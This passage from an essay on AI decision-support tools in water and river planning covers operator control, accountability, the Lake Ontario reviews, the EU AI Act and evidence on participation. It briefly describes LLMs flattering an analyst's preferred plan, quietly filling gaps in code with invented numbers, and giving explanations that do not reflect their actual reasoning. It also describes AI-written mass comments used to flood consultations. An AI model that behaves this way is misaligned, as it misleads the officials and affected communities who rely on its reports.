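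These conflicts were between friends, relatives and partners, and newer LLMs may flatter less. But the person who types the most into a planning tool is often the sponsor's own analyst. If the analyst asks why plan A is best, a flattering LLM will give reasons that it is, and these may go into the official report. The analyst could instead ask for the best case for each plan, without revealing a preference, and check whether the answer changes when the prompt says a fisher is asking.

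### Depending on one supplier

The operator depends in turn on the company that trained the LLM. In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) argue that a "participatory ceiling" limits how far affected communities can shape a model meant for almost every use. When developers invite participation, people may vote on principles or rate answers, but they rarely decide what data the developer uses or whether it builds the model. Suresh and colleagues see more room for influence in shared rules for a field, such as journalism, and in particular applications. A river council could therefore control the instructions and documents in its tool, but the tool would still inherit the underlying model's biases.

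The supplier can also replace the model. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5. After complaints, it restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. If that happened halfway through a consultation, the fishers interviewed in March and the irrigators interviewed in September would have talked to different systems. A careful operator would keep a fixed set of test questions and make sure a second company's model could do the job.

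Suppliers can matter even when the AI has a minor role. The Murray–Darling Basin Authority's *2026 Basin Plan Review Submission Guidelines* said that generative AI might group and summarise submissions in a closed system, and that the company Converlens would host them. The June report describes a more traditional process, in which the Authority tagged submissions by keyword and staff then read them. The advance notice was useful, but it did not specify which model might process the submissions or what instructions it would have.

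### Whose instructions the model follows

AI developers set some limits on operators. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, distinguishes between the company, operators and users. Claude should treat an operator rather like a fairly trusted employer, and follow unusual instructions if they plausibly have a legitimate business reason. Operators may restrict what Claude does for users, but may not turn it against users' basic interests. Claude should also tell users what it cannot help with, even if it cannot explain why.

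OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, in October 2026. Earlier versions relied on a chain of command that put OpenAI's rules first, then the operator's instructions, then the user's. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and it means that, within OpenAI's firm boundaries, models should serve what people value. Instructions are ordinarily the clearest sign of what people value.

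People who give no instructions have a weaker position under either document. Under the constitution, Claude is to be considerate and honest towards people it is not working for, but not to represent them. OpenAI's values of harm minimisation and care could protect such people too. Neither value gives the fishers a say in the instructions, and a fisher who never opens the tool has expressed no intent for a model to be faithful to.

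The difference between the two approaches may matter little at the reservoir. If the agency tells the LLM to discuss only plans A and B, the LLM will probably comply because the instruction has a plausible administrative reason. A fisher who asks about plan C should at least learn that the tool cannot discuss it, but one who doesn't know that C exists won't ask. These documents also describe how the companies want their models to behave, but they aren't evidence of how the models actually behave. The rules in them can stop some abuses by an operator, but the parties still need to agree on the operator's instructions.

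### Flooding the consultation

Outsiders can also distort a tool by feeding it large numbers of comments. In June 2025 the air-quality agency for much of Southern California voted 7–5 against rules to phase down gas furnaces and water heaters. The Los Angeles Times later reported that opponents had sent more than 20,000 comments through CiviClick, a campaign platform that advertises its use of AI. When the agency's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not sent comments.

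That does not show how many of the comments were false, or whether they changed the vote. Cost was a serious objection to the rules, and people who use AI to express their own views are still taking part. Mass-produced fake comments are also older than LLMs. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments in a 2017 federal consultation on internet rules were fake, and that a campaign funded by broadband companies had produced more than 8 million of them.

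Agencies have been able to group identical letters and count them as one campaign, but an LLM can defeat this by writing 20,000 different letters that make the same point. Counts of themes would then be an even poorer measure of support. In the Independent Water Commission's review, they already depended on who organised campaigns. Checking identities would help, but it might deter a tenant who fears a landlord from commenting. It would be safer to measure support with a properly drawn sample and to treat comments as a source of arguments and local facts, where a repeated point adds nothing.

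A sponsor can also dismiss unwelcome comments by claiming that machines wrote them, so it should have to show that it checked comments on both sides in the same way.

### The sponsor's defence

Sponsors have good reasons to keep some control. River models cost a great deal to build and maintain, and the fishers could not pay for one. Someone also has to decide when to stop adding questions and produce a result. The Authority has legal duties to review the Plan and consider submissions, which a court can enforce, but workshop participants are not legally accountable if their advice leads to a shortage of drinking water.

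Some restrictions on an LLM are sensible. An agency should be able to stop its tool from promising compensation the agency has no power to pay, or from telling one farmer what another said. It may also need to keep a few instructions private if publishing them would help people get around the tool's safeguards.

But a minister can be responsible for a decision without controlling everything that people know about it. A minister could publish a model showing that the river needs 4,000 gigalitres and then choose 2,750 to protect farming towns. Voters and courts could judge that choice, and irrigators could defend it openly. It might well be unlawful, because the Water Act puts environmental needs ahead of social and economic ones. The Commissioner for the River Murray noted in 2022 that Parliament could have required a plan merely "informed" by science, which might have left more room for lawful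 compromise. A government that wants that room can ask Parliament to change the Act.

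## Holding the tool and its owners to account

Voters and courts can judge a minister's choice of plan only if the minister has to explain it and they can act on the answer. In 2007, the political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability in similar terms, as a relationship in which one party has to justify its conduct to another, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the first party may face consequences. Applying this definition to a decision-support tool means settling who must explain their conduct, to whom, on what record, and with what consequences. The answers will differ for the modeller, the operator and the decision-maker because they do different jobs.

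| Who must explain | To whom | On what record | With what consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modeller | Stakeholders and outside modellers | Assumptions, code and data | Has to correct the model and run it again |
| Operator | Everyone the tool interviews or advises | Instructions, documents and a dated list of changes | Has to repeat the affected work, or loses the contract |
| Decision-maker | Voters and courts | Predicted effects of each plan, and reasons for the choice | A court can cancel the decision, and voters can remove a politician |

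A gap in one column can make the others useless. In the Murray–Darling Basin, outsiders lacked the modelling files. If the irrigation agency at the hypothetical reservoir published every file but never had to correct errors, the fishers could prove that the model was wrong and still get the same plan.

The software itself can't be held to account, because it can't lose a contract or an election. An LLM can produce an explanation, but the explanation may not describe how it actually reached its answer. If an official says the AI recommended plan A, the official still has to explain why the agency followed the recommendation.

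### Records that outsiders can check

The easiest place to start is a log of assumptions. Each entry gives the assumption, its source, the date, anyone who disputes it, and how the ranking of plans would change if it were wrong. For the stranded fish, an entry might record that the 60% death rate is the modellers' guess, that the irrigators say 20%, and that plan B would overtake plan C at the lower figure. Because the disputed rate affects the ranking, a field survey of the fish would be worth its cost. The Thai researchers kept a similar logbook of their own choices as facilitators.

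Modellers can't log assumptions they haven't noticed, so other people need a way to add entries to the log. This matters more when an LLM writes the code, because it may fill a gap with a plausible number without mentioning it. The modellers could have a second LLM list every number in the program that has no entry in the log, and then check the list themselves.

Open code and data also let outsiders check the results. A simple test is whether a stranger can run the files on another computer and get the published table. For an LLM tool, the stranger also needs the exact version of the model, its settings, the operator's instructions and the documents it searched. LLMs can answer the same question differently each time, so the operator should keep the original answers too. Some material has to stay private, such as a tenant's interview or the location of a rare spawning ground, but a reviewer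 whom both sides trust could still examine it.

Opening the tool's code to inspection helps stakeholders more if they can afford a modeller. The irrigators' association could hire a consultant to search the code for errors that hurt irrigators, leaving errors that hurt fishers uncorrected. A sponsor that wants a fair check could pay for a few weeks of work by an expert the fishers choose.

Opponents can also build a rival model. Comparing the two models can be useful if both sides test the same plans with the same indicators, though planners have good reason to dread "duelling models". Suppose the agency's model predicts 220 days of environmental flow a year under plan C, and the fishers' model predicts 180. The two models use different figures for leakage from the canals and for future rainfall. Using the fishers' leakage figure in the agency's model lowers its prediction to 190, and also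 using their rainfall figure lowers it to 180. Leakage, which can be measured, therefore accounts for 30 of the 40 days.

LLMs make a second model much easier to build, but they also let a party build fifty models and publish only the one it likes. Both sides could guard against this by agreeing on the data and the plans before they start, and by publishing every run.

### Two reviews of the Lake Ontario work

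Independent reviewers can examine what stakeholders lack the time and training to check. Their findings depend on what they are allowed to examine and when. Two outside bodies reviewed the long search for new rules at Lake Ontario, at different stages.

The IJC asked the US National Research Council and the Royal Society of Canada to assess the studies and models behind the candidate plans. The Council's *Toward Adaptive Management*, the concluding chapter of the 2006 review, reports weaknesses on all ten of its scientific criteria, although it praises the new environmental indicators. Poor documentation was the most common problem, and the shared model at the centre of the process was the least documented. The technical work groups had not yet confirmed that the model represented their work correctly.

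The treatment of uncertainty was a more serious problem. The model applied an unexplained 10% criterion to the environmental indicators and included no estimate of uncertainty for the economic ones. The reviewers concluded that nobody could tell whether the differences between plans were significant. For example, if the model could easily be wrong by 15%, the fact that one plan appears to give 8% more marsh than another is little reason to rank it higher.

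The parts of the model were also not fully connected. One part calculated how erosion changed the water depth near the shore, but the part that estimated effects on wetlands did not use the new depths. The model had no scenarios for rising coastal property values, which gave some scientific support to the south-shore owners' later complaint about outdated property values.

The review had large gaps of its own. The committee read selected documents, some of them unfinished, and did not examine the work on hydrology, shipping or hydropower. It assessed the science used to compare the plans but not the plans themselves. The review started in the last year of a five-year study, too late to fix faults in the research. Its short-term advice was therefore mainly to document the research better and tell decision-makers about the research's limits. An earlier review could have led to better data.

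The second review came after the 2017 flood, when New York's two senators asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, to look at Plan 2014. GAO's *Lake Ontario-St. Lawrence River Plan* (2020) compared the IJC's 18-year process with a framework for making decisions under risk. The framework's steps include defining objectives, identifying options, assessing uncertainties and engaging stakeholders. GAO found the process "generally consistent" with the framework, but did not evaluate how well the IJC had carried out each step.

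GAO credited the IJC with assessing uncertainties such as climate change, while the National Research Council had earlier judged the handling of uncertainty in the 2006 models too weak for decision-making. Both reviews could be right. The IJC improved some of its work in between, but a reviewer using a checklist of steps would give the same credit to a good assessment and a poor one.

GAO also interviewed 14 organisations, including marinas, town governments and environmental groups. Twelve had concerns about the IJC's communication, nine about the plan's rules and ten about how the IJC was applying them. GAO chose the organisations from those who had commented on the plan in 2013, and warned that their views do not represent stakeholders in general. The Mohawks of Akwesasne were not among the 14. GAO's three questions did not include whether the plan had made the flooding worse, which many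 owners most wanted to know.

### A right to contest the output

A reviewer reports to whoever commissioned the review. A fisher who finds a mistake needs a more direct route, which could work like this for an interview with an LLM:

1. The operator sends the fisher the summary next to the fisher's own words.
2. The fisher marks what is wrong or missing.
3. Within a fixed time, the operator corrects the summary or gives written reasons for refusing.
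4. If the fisher still disagrees, a person whom the operator did not appoint decides.
5. If the fisher wins, the operator repeats every later step that used the summary, such as the count of themes or the weights in the model.

The fifth step makes the others effective. Without it, the agency could correct the summary in an appendix but keep the plan it had based on the mistake.

Participants in AI projects rarely have rights like these. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 research papers whose authors reported using participatory methods to design an AI system, and interviewed 12 of the researchers.

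| What participants could do | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Influence the user interface | 80 |
| Help shape the system's purpose and scope | 8 |
| Influence the AI model itself, such as what it optimises | 8 |
| Take part throughout the project | 3 |
| Rule out the use of AI | 0 |

Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the projects. Most of the projects that asked people for their preferences or values did so only once. The interviewed researchers often wanted to share more power, but said managers, funders, deadlines and laws prevented it.

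The zero in the last row is less damning than it looks because the review covered only AI projects, so it would probably have missed any community that rejected AI at the start. The other figures depend on what researchers reported in published papers, which may leave out some informal influence. Even so, people who advise on a screen's colours and wording have very little control over which plan the tool recommends.

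*Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) argues that participation needs legal force. As long as developers decide whom to invite and which suggestions to use, even generous developers hold arbitrary power, because they can stop listening whenever they like. The paper compares this to living under a benevolent dictator. It proposes that the law require an independent party in the design process, who would suggest which stakeholders to include and check how developers used their input. Developers would have to disclose what input they received and how they used it, and participants could contest the result.

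The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich objects that participation is expensive and can lead to worse decisions. Himmelreich thinks these drawbacks would be justified if AI itself introduced coercion or pervasive effects, but that it generally doesn't. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies can no longer avoid AI systems. This dispute matters less for a river, because the agency that closes the gates has coercive power over the fishers whether or not it uses AI, and that power gives them a claim to be heard. Himmelreich's point about cost still applies, and a supposedly independent party whom the sponsor appoints and can dismiss would add cost without much independence.

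### What the law requires now

The EU's AI Act gives the fishers less than they might expect. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment postponed the rules for a list of "high-risk" uses to 2 December 2027. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system already applies. An LLM that interviews fishers in the EU should therefore make clear that it is not a person.

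Most planning tools for rivers will probably not count as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an AI system for water supply qualifies only if it is a safety component and a member state has designated the organisation using it as critical. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives a pressure sensor in a water network as an example. It excludes an electricity assistant that predicts demand and makes recommendations, because it has no direct safety function. A tool that compares reservoir plans looks much more like the assistant.

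AI used in mediation or arbitration can also be high-risk. Under the European Commission's draft, the proceedings must have legal effects for the parties, and the tool must help the body running them to interpret the facts and the law and apply the law to the facts. A tool that helps an arbitrator apply water law in a binding decision would qualify, but a facilitator's LLM that suggests terms for a voluntary agreement probably would not.

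The Act's right to an explanation is even narrower. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, people significantly affected by a decision can ask for its main elements and the role a high-risk system played in it. But the article excludes critical infrastructure, so the fishers would not have this right even if a water-supply tool counted as high-risk. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, points out that the right matters only where data-protection law does not already provide one. That law mainly covers decisions that software makes about individuals without human involvement, whereas people using a decision-support tool make the decision themselves.

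The Act also does little to make organisations consult stakeholders. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an opinion piece by Maas and Moreno Inglés on the OECD's AI policy site, states that the Act requires stakeholder involvement. This seems too strong, because under the introductory recitals it quotes, providers should involve stakeholders "when relevant" and organisations using high-risk systems "could" do so.

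Environmental law is more useful to the fishers, and it applies whatever software the agency uses. The Aarhus Convention of 1998, which binds the EU and most European countries, covers environmental plans and many large projects, including big new dams. It requires authorities to let the public take part early, while all options are open, and to take due account of the result. The EU's Water Framework Directive of 2000 requires authorities to publish draft river basin plans, allow at least six months for written comments, and give access on request to the background documents and information they used.

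The fishers could argue that this last duty covers the model's files, an LLM's instructions and the list of documents the LLM searched, although the Directive predates such tools and does not mention them. None of these laws gives participants a vote, so an authority can take due account of the fishers' comments and still choose plan A, as long as it can defend its reasons.

### Setting a date to revise the plan

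The group can learn how accurate its predictions are only after the decision, however much it consults beforehand. To judge them then, it has to write down the range of results it expects before deciding, and agree on what result would reopen the decision. At the reservoir, it might predict 180 to 220 days of environmental flow a year under plan B, and agree that the council must reconsider the plan if the three-year average falls below 170 days. The fishers would then not have to persuade anyone that the shortfall was serious enough to reopen the decision.

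The National Research Council recommended an approach of this kind, called adaptive management, for Lake Ontario. It warned that a plan without regular updates would probably become inadequate within years or decades. In a passive version, managers monitor the effects of a plan and adjust it. In an active version, they also vary the rules deliberately to learn how the lake responds. Managers learn more from the active version, but the Council estimated that it could cost about as much per year as the original study, and shoreline owners might object to being part of an experiment.

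Fourteen years later, GAO found that the IJC's new strategy for adaptive management still did not fully explain how the IJC would decide whether Plan 2014's rules needed to change. Without criteria for that decision, a review can collect years of data while the parties argue about which results would justify a change. The IJC agreed with GAO's recommendations and was already starting its early review of the plan.

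The group also has to decide what happens if it can't agree by the revision date. If the old plan continues, whoever benefits from it has a reason to stall, as the south-shore owners did before Plan 2014. If the plan lapses and a guaranteed minimum flow replaces it, the irrigators have the stronger reason to negotiate. The default determines what everyone gets without an agreement, so it may matter more than the date.

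AI tools also need revision dates, because a new model or document can change their advice overnight. *To be truly participative* observes that control usually returns to the builder or sponsor once a system launches. Its author is helping to develop a crisis-reporting system in Malawi in which community councils are meant to oversee data practices, model updates and deployment, but the project is too new to show whether the councils will keep their authority. Travel, translation and payments for participants cost more than a typical AI development budget. A river council that already meets regularly could provide this oversight more cheaply.

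### Does participation improve the result?

All these instruments take time and money, and the case for them is partly that they lead to better decisions. *How do environmental governance processes shape evaluation of outcomes by stakeholders?* describes claims about participation's social and ecological outcomes as "often presumed, but rarely proven". Jager, Challies and colleagues point out in *Participation improves environmental governance* that most of the evidence comes from single cases or small groups of cases.

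Jens Newig and colleagues therefore combined published case studies of 305 public environmental decisions in 22 Western democracies, using a common set of questions to turn each written account into numbers. They compared how participatory each process was with how strong the environmental provisions were in the resulting plan, agreement or permit. They separated three aspects of participation: how many kinds of people took part, how intensively they communicated, and how much power over the decision they received.

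More participatory processes generally produced stronger environmental provisions. Delegated power was the most consistent predictor, more reliable than the number of people included. Participants in AI projects seldom get that power, although helping to design a tool is different from deciding what happens to a river.

The main difficulty is that agencies are not randomly chosen to share power. An agency that cares about the environment may be more willing to do so, and would have protected the river anyway. In this invented set of 100 decisions, sharing power makes no difference at all:

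| Agency | Shares power? | Decisions | With strong protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the environment | Yes | 40 | 32 |
| Favours the environment | No | 10 | 8 |
| Does not | Yes | 10 | 2 |
| Does not | No | 40 | 8 |

Agencies that favour the environment protect it in 80% of cases and other agencies do so in 20%, whether or not they share power. Yet 34 of the 50 decisions with shared power strongly protect the environment, compared with 16 of the 50 without shared power. Anyone who ignored the agencies' attitudes would wrongly conclude that sharing power doubles the chance of strong protection.

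Newig and colleagues anticipated this and accounted for the agency's intentions. Those intentions had a large effect, but participation still made a difference, which makes the result much more convincing than a simple comparison. It still doesn't prove cause, because the researchers had to infer an agency's intentions from what others wrote about the case, often after the outcome was known. Agencies may also share power mainly when the dispute is mild or the participants already agree. Scholars may prefer to write about processes that worked, and results from wealthy democracies may not apply to a village like Mae Salaep.

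The study also measured the strength of the environmental provisions in written decisions, not whether the river recovered. Challies, Newig and colleagues note that researchers have paid little attention to whether authorities carry out what participants decide. Strong environmental provisions are also only one kind of success. The fishers would welcome them, but a town that ran short of water might not. If an agency delegated the decision to the irrigators alone, the fish could easily end up worse off.

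An agency that renews many similar water permits each year could run a better test. It could randomly choose which local groups get a binding vote and which are only consulted, then compare the resulting permits and the condition of the rivers several years later.
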